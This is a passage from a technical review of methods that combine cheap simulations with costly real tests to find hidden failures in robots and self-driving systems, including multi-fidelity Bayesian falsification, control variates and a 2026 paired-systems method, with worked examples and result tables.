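| 25 | 39.1 | 52.1 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

Correcting the simulator with the pair at 10 m/s leaves most of the hidden failures undetected, and correcting it with the pair at 25 m/s wrongly labels safe speeds from 16.5 to 19.0 m/s as unsafe. The error grows with speed, so the correction should grow too. If the validator has pairs at 10 and 20 m/s and draws a straight line between their errors, the estimated limit is 18.9 m/s.

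Multiplying every simulated distance by 4/3 would be exactly right for this car. It would be wrong for the car with the slow brakes described earlier, whose error is proportional to its speed and not to its stopping distance. Multi-fidelity methods, which combine cheap and costly sources of results, often allow for both kinds of error:

R_real(z) = η · R_sim(z) + δ(z).

Here η is a constant scale and δ(z) is the remaining difference, which a Gaussian process learns from the data. In the braking example, η is 4/3 and δ is zero. If k is the kernel for the simulated risk, the covariance between a simulated result in scenario z and a real one in z′ is η · k(z, z′). The 2024 method sets this covariance to zero when selecting its predictor's settings.

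No formula of this kind can predict an abrupt error, such as the one at the edge of the robot arm's workspace, from runs that never trigger it.

### Learned corrections in design and testing

In the early 2010s, Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux used paired results to learn simulator error in evolutionary robotics. In their method, the transferability approach, they ran a few controllers both in simulation and on the robot, measured how much the behaviour differed, and fitted a model to predict that difference for other controllers. Their evolutionary algorithm then favoured controllers with a high simulated score and a small predicted difference. About ten experiments on the physical robot were enough to find controllers that worked on it.

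A designer uses a model of the simulator's error to avoid behaviour that the simulator gets wrong. A validator instead looks for such behaviour, because a scenario that passes in simulation but has a large predicted error is worth testing.

*Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) applies the formula with η and δ to the search for failures. At each step, the algorithm chooses a scenario and a simulator to run it in. It picks the run that it estimates will most reduce the uncertainty about the worst scenario per unit of computation. Suppose a run in a simpler simulator takes 1 unit of computation and would remove 0.3 bits of uncertainty, while a run in a detailed simulator takes 5 units and would remove 1 bit. The algorithm picks the simpler simulator, because that run would remove 0.3 bits per unit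 and the detailed one only 0.2.

The detailed level in their experiments was also a simulator. They made the less accurate one by adding noise to the detailed simulator's states or rounding them to two decimal places, and they assumed the 5:1 cost ratio. In three standard exercises (balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill and landing a spacecraft), the method used roughly 10% to 24% fewer detailed runs than a search with the detailed simulator alone. For the spacecraft, though, that search found the most severe failures on average.

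The 2024 extension, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, added three driving tasks and a third simulator of intermediate detail. It also replaced the simulators' assumed costs with measured ones, based on running time and the similarity of their trajectories. The cost per genuine failure, meaning one that the most detailed simulator confirmed, fell by 2.7% to 70%, depending on the task and the number of simulators.

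That saving came from using runs that took less computation, not from needing fewer runs. For the same number of runs, a search using only the detailed simulator found more failures in four of the five tasks. Again, no task involved a real machine, and the researchers chose the differences between simulators, such as a shorter time step, extra wind or more aggressive traffic.

### When a cheap simulator is too poor to help

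A low-fidelity simulator can be so inaccurate that the high-fidelity runs needed to correct it use up the computation it saves. Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, measured this for a car that must slow down when another vehicle cuts in. They wanted to estimate the accident rate over 414,770 recorded cut-in events. Their high-fidelity simulator was a simple driving model that updates every 0.2 seconds, and their low-fidelity simulators were the same model with longer time steps.

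They learned the difference between the two levels and chose each run by its benefit per unit of cost. One costly run counts as one unit. The third column gives the cost at which 70% of repeated searches came within 10% of the true rate:

| Cheap model's time step (s) | Error in the accident rate if used alone | Cost of an accurate estimate | Cheap runs per costly run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheap model | – | 82 | – |
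| 0.5 | 8% | 42 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 19% | 38 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 25% | 39 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 217% | more than 60 | 4.1 |

A model with an error of 25% still halved the computation needed. The five-second model needs only a twenty-fifth as much computation per run as the most demanding model, but it predicts accidents throughout a region that is safe. The algorithm chose it less often than the two-second model, even though it needs less computation. Gong and colleagues also ran it 200 times at the start, which skewed the first estimates, so a smaller initial batch might have worked better.

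In a typical search, the simulator runs were spread across all scenarios, while the real test runs were concentrated near the boundary between safe and unsafe ones. This division makes sense because an error far from the boundary rarely changes whether a scenario is judged safe.

Sinha and colleagues at Waymo used a similar model to find failures and estimate their rate at the same time. They described each of 44,911 short segments of logged driving with 12 numbers. The high-fidelity evaluation used 32 simulated rollouts of a segment, and the low-fidelity evaluation used five of those 32. A segment counted as a failure if its time to collision, summarised cautiously across the rollouts, fell below a threshold that 1% of segments failed to meet.

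For each segment, a Gaussian process gives a probability p of failure. The method picks runs that are expected to lower the average of p(1 − p) the most for their cost. This quantity is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so the search concentrates on segments whose outcome is in doubt. After spending the equivalent of 50 costly evaluations, Sinha and colleagues drew about 2,250 segments at random, with higher chances for those that seemed likely to fail:

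| How the first 50 units were spent | Share of all failures found |
|---|---|
| Chosen runs at both levels | 51% |
| Random runs at both levels | 46% |
| Chosen runs at the costly level only | 39% |
| Random runs at the costly level only | 37% |

Simple random sampling without a model found 5%. The low-fidelity runs therefore contributed more to finding failures than choosing runs carefully did. Because the team knew each segment's chance of selection, it could also reweight the results to get an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, with about a sixteenth of the variance of random sampling.

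These results do not show that the model can correct a biased simulator. Five rollouts drawn at random from a set of 32 differ from the full set mainly by chance, whereas a simulator that models the brakes incorrectly is wrong in the same direction every time. The final step also needs thousands of high-fidelity evaluations, which is practical in a simulator but not with only 20 or 30 real runs.

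### Estimating an average is a different task

Paired results can also improve estimates of a robot's average performance. *Leveraging Correlation Across Test Platforms for Variance-Reduced Metric Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with control variates, a standard statistical technique. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* likewise combines a few real tests with many simulated ones to estimate overall performance.

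Suppose the validator draws n scenarios at random and runs each one on both systems, with real risks r_i and simulated risks s_i. The validator then runs k more random scenarios in the simulator only. The estimate of the average real risk is

(1/n) Σ (r_i − β s_i) + β · (1/k) Σ s_j,

where the second sum covers the extra simulated runs. If the n paired scenarios happen to be easier than usual, their simulated risks will be lower than those of the k extra ones, and the formula raises the estimate to compensate.

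The simulator's bias cancels out, because each s value appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. The estimate is therefore right on average for any fixed β, and the validator can choose the β that makes it least noisy. Its variance is

Var(r)/n − 2β · Cov(r, s)/n + β² · Var(s) · (1/n + 1/k).

This is smallest when

β = k/(n + k) · Cov(r, s)/Var(s),

and the variance is then

Var(r)/n · (1 − k/(n + k) · ρ²),

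where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated risks. Because ρ is squared, a weak correlation is of almost no use. With 30 real runs and an unlimited number of simulated ones, the best possible gains are:

| Correlation ρ | Reduction in variance | Equivalent number of real runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2% | 31 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 158 |

Control variates make the estimate of average risk more precise, but they do not direct the real runs towards failures. If the robot fails in 2% of scenarios, 30 random runs contain 0.6 failures on average, and there is a 55% chance that they contain none. With a correlation of 0.9, the validator could estimate the average risk as precisely as with 158 real runs and still have no failure to show the engineers.

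Runs aimed at failures, by contrast, do not give the failure rate directly. Recovering it would require known selection probabilities, like those Waymo's team used.

### A correction for each scenario

In August 2026, Parashar and a team from MIT and NVIDIA adapted control variates for finding failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* replaces the single average over all scenarios with a separate average over the neighbourhood of each candidate scenario. If the neighbourhood includes every scenario, the formula becomes the one used by Luo and colleagues.

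A validator does not have enough real runs to make several around every candidate, so the paired-systems method trains a surrogate, usually a neural network, on the real runs made so far. It then applies the formula above within each candidate's neighbourhood, using the surrogate's predictions in place of the real risks r_i.

Take the braking car at 20 m/s, with a neighbourhood from 18 to 22 m/s, and suppose for now that the surrogate is perfect. The method draws three speeds for the pairs, all of which happen to be below 20 m/s:

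| Speed (m/s) | Surrogate's prediction (m) | Simulator's result (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 18.0 | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| 18.5 | 28.5 | 21.4 |
| 19.5 | 31.7 | 23.8 |
| Average | 29.1 | 21.8 |

The surrogate's average of 29.1 m is below the threshold of 30 m, so the candidate looks safe. The method also has nine simulated results spread evenly over the neighbourhood, with an average of 25.1 m. The surrogate's predictions are always 4/3 of the simulator's, so β is 9/12 × 4/3 = 1. The corrected estimate is

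29.1 − 21.8 + 25.1 = 32.4 m.

The true average over the neighbourhood is 33.4 m. The correction has moved the candidate to the right side of the threshold.

If the surrogate predicts 5 m too little at every speed, the covariance does not change, so β is still 1 and the estimate falls to 27.4 m. The failure is hidden again. More simulated runs would not reveal it, because the formula corrects for an unlucky draw of speeds, not for errors in the surrogate. The proof in the paired-systems paper covers only the reduction in variance. The paper acknowledges that the surrogate may be biased, particularly because it learns from tests chosen for their high risk instead of from a random sample.

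This correction is weaker than subtracting a simulated result from a real one. Real runs enter the formula only through the surrogate, so the simulator can reduce the variance of the surrogate's estimate but cannot change its average value.

### Spreading the tests out

Searching only for high predicted risk tends to find the same failure repeatedly. The paired-systems method counters this by using mutual information, which measures how much the uncertainty about one unknown would fall if we learned another.

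The method first groups the tested scenarios into clusters. For each candidate, it considers two unknowns: Z, which is the cluster the candidate belongs to or "new" if it belongs to none, and R, which is whether testing it would reveal new territory. The score is

I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A candidate in the middle of a cluster scores low because a test there would almost certainly reveal nothing new. One whose membership is in doubt scores higher.

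As the paper describes, the rule also favours candidates far from all earlier tests, but under its formulas this holds only up to a point. The probability that a candidate is "new" is 1/(W + 1), where W adds up its closeness to each cluster. With a single cluster of spread l, this probability is 88% at a distance of 2l and 99.97% at 4l. The score is a mutual information, so it cannot exceed H(Z), which shrinks as membership becomes certain. The score is therefore at most 0.53 bits at 2l and 0.004 bits at 4l. In practice the rule should prefer scenarios a moderate distance away, unlike the farthest-point rule of 2024. That may be an advantage if the most distant scenarios are unrealistic.

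The complete search works as follows:

1. Run some random scenarios on the real system and train the surrogate on them.
2. Keep the candidates with the highest mutual information.
3. Of these, keep the ones whose corrected risk is above the failure threshold.
4. Divide them into clusters, run the real system on the scenario nearest each cluster's centre, and retrain the surrogate.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the test budget runs out.

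Unlike the 2024 method, the new one uses its later real runs to test predicted failures, so it finds a hidden failure only if the surrogate has already learned enough to predict it.

### Results on four tasks

The team tried the method on four pairs of systems, and only one of the costly systems was a physical robot:

| Task | Cheap system | Costly system |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped following speed commands | Physics simulation | Real Unitree Go2 robot |
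| KITTI, detecting vehicles on the road | Synthetic copies of road scenes | Recorded real images |
| nuPlan, planning a car's path | Replay of driving logs | Simulation that reacts to the car |
| SIMPLER, grasping a drink can | Simulator | Simulator with extra visual noise |

The quadruped had a budget of 30 real runs, ten of them random, and a scenario consisted of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. A run failed if the average error in following these commands exceeded 0.7. The team compared the method with Waymo's and averaged two complete searches for each. The shares of runs that exceeded three levels of error were:

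| Error of at least | Paired-systems method | Waymo's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 0% |

The difference at 0.7 is no larger than the variation between searches. The severe failures are more interesting, but two searches are too few to tell how often Waymo's method would miss them.

The mismatch in this task was also unusual because the simulated and real robots differed in their controllers as well as their dynamics. The simulated robot walked using a policy trained by reinforcement learning, while the real one used the manufacturer's "sports mode". In the failures the team illustrates, the real robot came close to the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. Some of the same commands might have succeeded in a larger area.

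KITTI provides the best evidence that the simulator contributed something. The team compared the full method with a version that ignored the simulator but drew just as many predictions from the surrogate. With the simulator, the surrogate's recall, the share of failures that it recognised, rose from 0.18 to 0.49. Removing other parts of the method gave these results, where "spread" measures how different the failures were from one another:

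| Version | Failure score above 0.5 | Failure score above 0.7 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Without the simulator | 14% | 2% | 0.79 |
| Without mutual information | 30% | 2% | 0.60 |
| Mutual information only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |

Mutual information made the failures more varied but reduced their number. The differences above 0.7 are too small to interpret without knowing how much results vary between searches, which the team does not report.

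The team argues that the simulator helped on KITTI because it captured differences between scenes that the scenes' numerical descriptions left out. This is plausible, but the variance proof does not show it, because the simulator never changes the expected estimate in the proof. The correlation between simulator and surrogate was about 0.5 on KITTI.

On nuPlan the correlation in failure regions was only about 0.15, and the simulator made little difference. The full method found failures in 32% of its tests, against 35% when it ignored the simulator. The failures were slightly more varied with the simulator (a spread of 0.98 against 0.95), and the gain was a little larger among the most severe ones. Both results fit the formula, in which a correlation of 0.15 can reduce the variance by only about 2%. A validator could therefore estimate the correlation from the first few pairs, though only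 roughly, before running thousands of simulations.

On SIMPLER, the search found scenarios in which the robot grasped the can in the imperfect simulator but failed in a second one. These are hidden failures as defined here, except that the second simulator took the place of reality. Each run in the imperfect simulator took about 83 seconds, so the team could do only 110.

The 2024 method served as a baseline on nuPlan and SIMPLER. On nuPlan, the new method found more failures, and more varied ones, than this baseline. The team attributes this to the older method's assumption that simulated failures also occur in the target system, which causes it to miss scenarios that fail only there. However, the baseline was adapted to search for worst-case scenarios, and on nuPlan it used a neural network instead of a Gaussian process. The team did not run it on the quadruped, so the two methods have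 not been compared on a physical robot.
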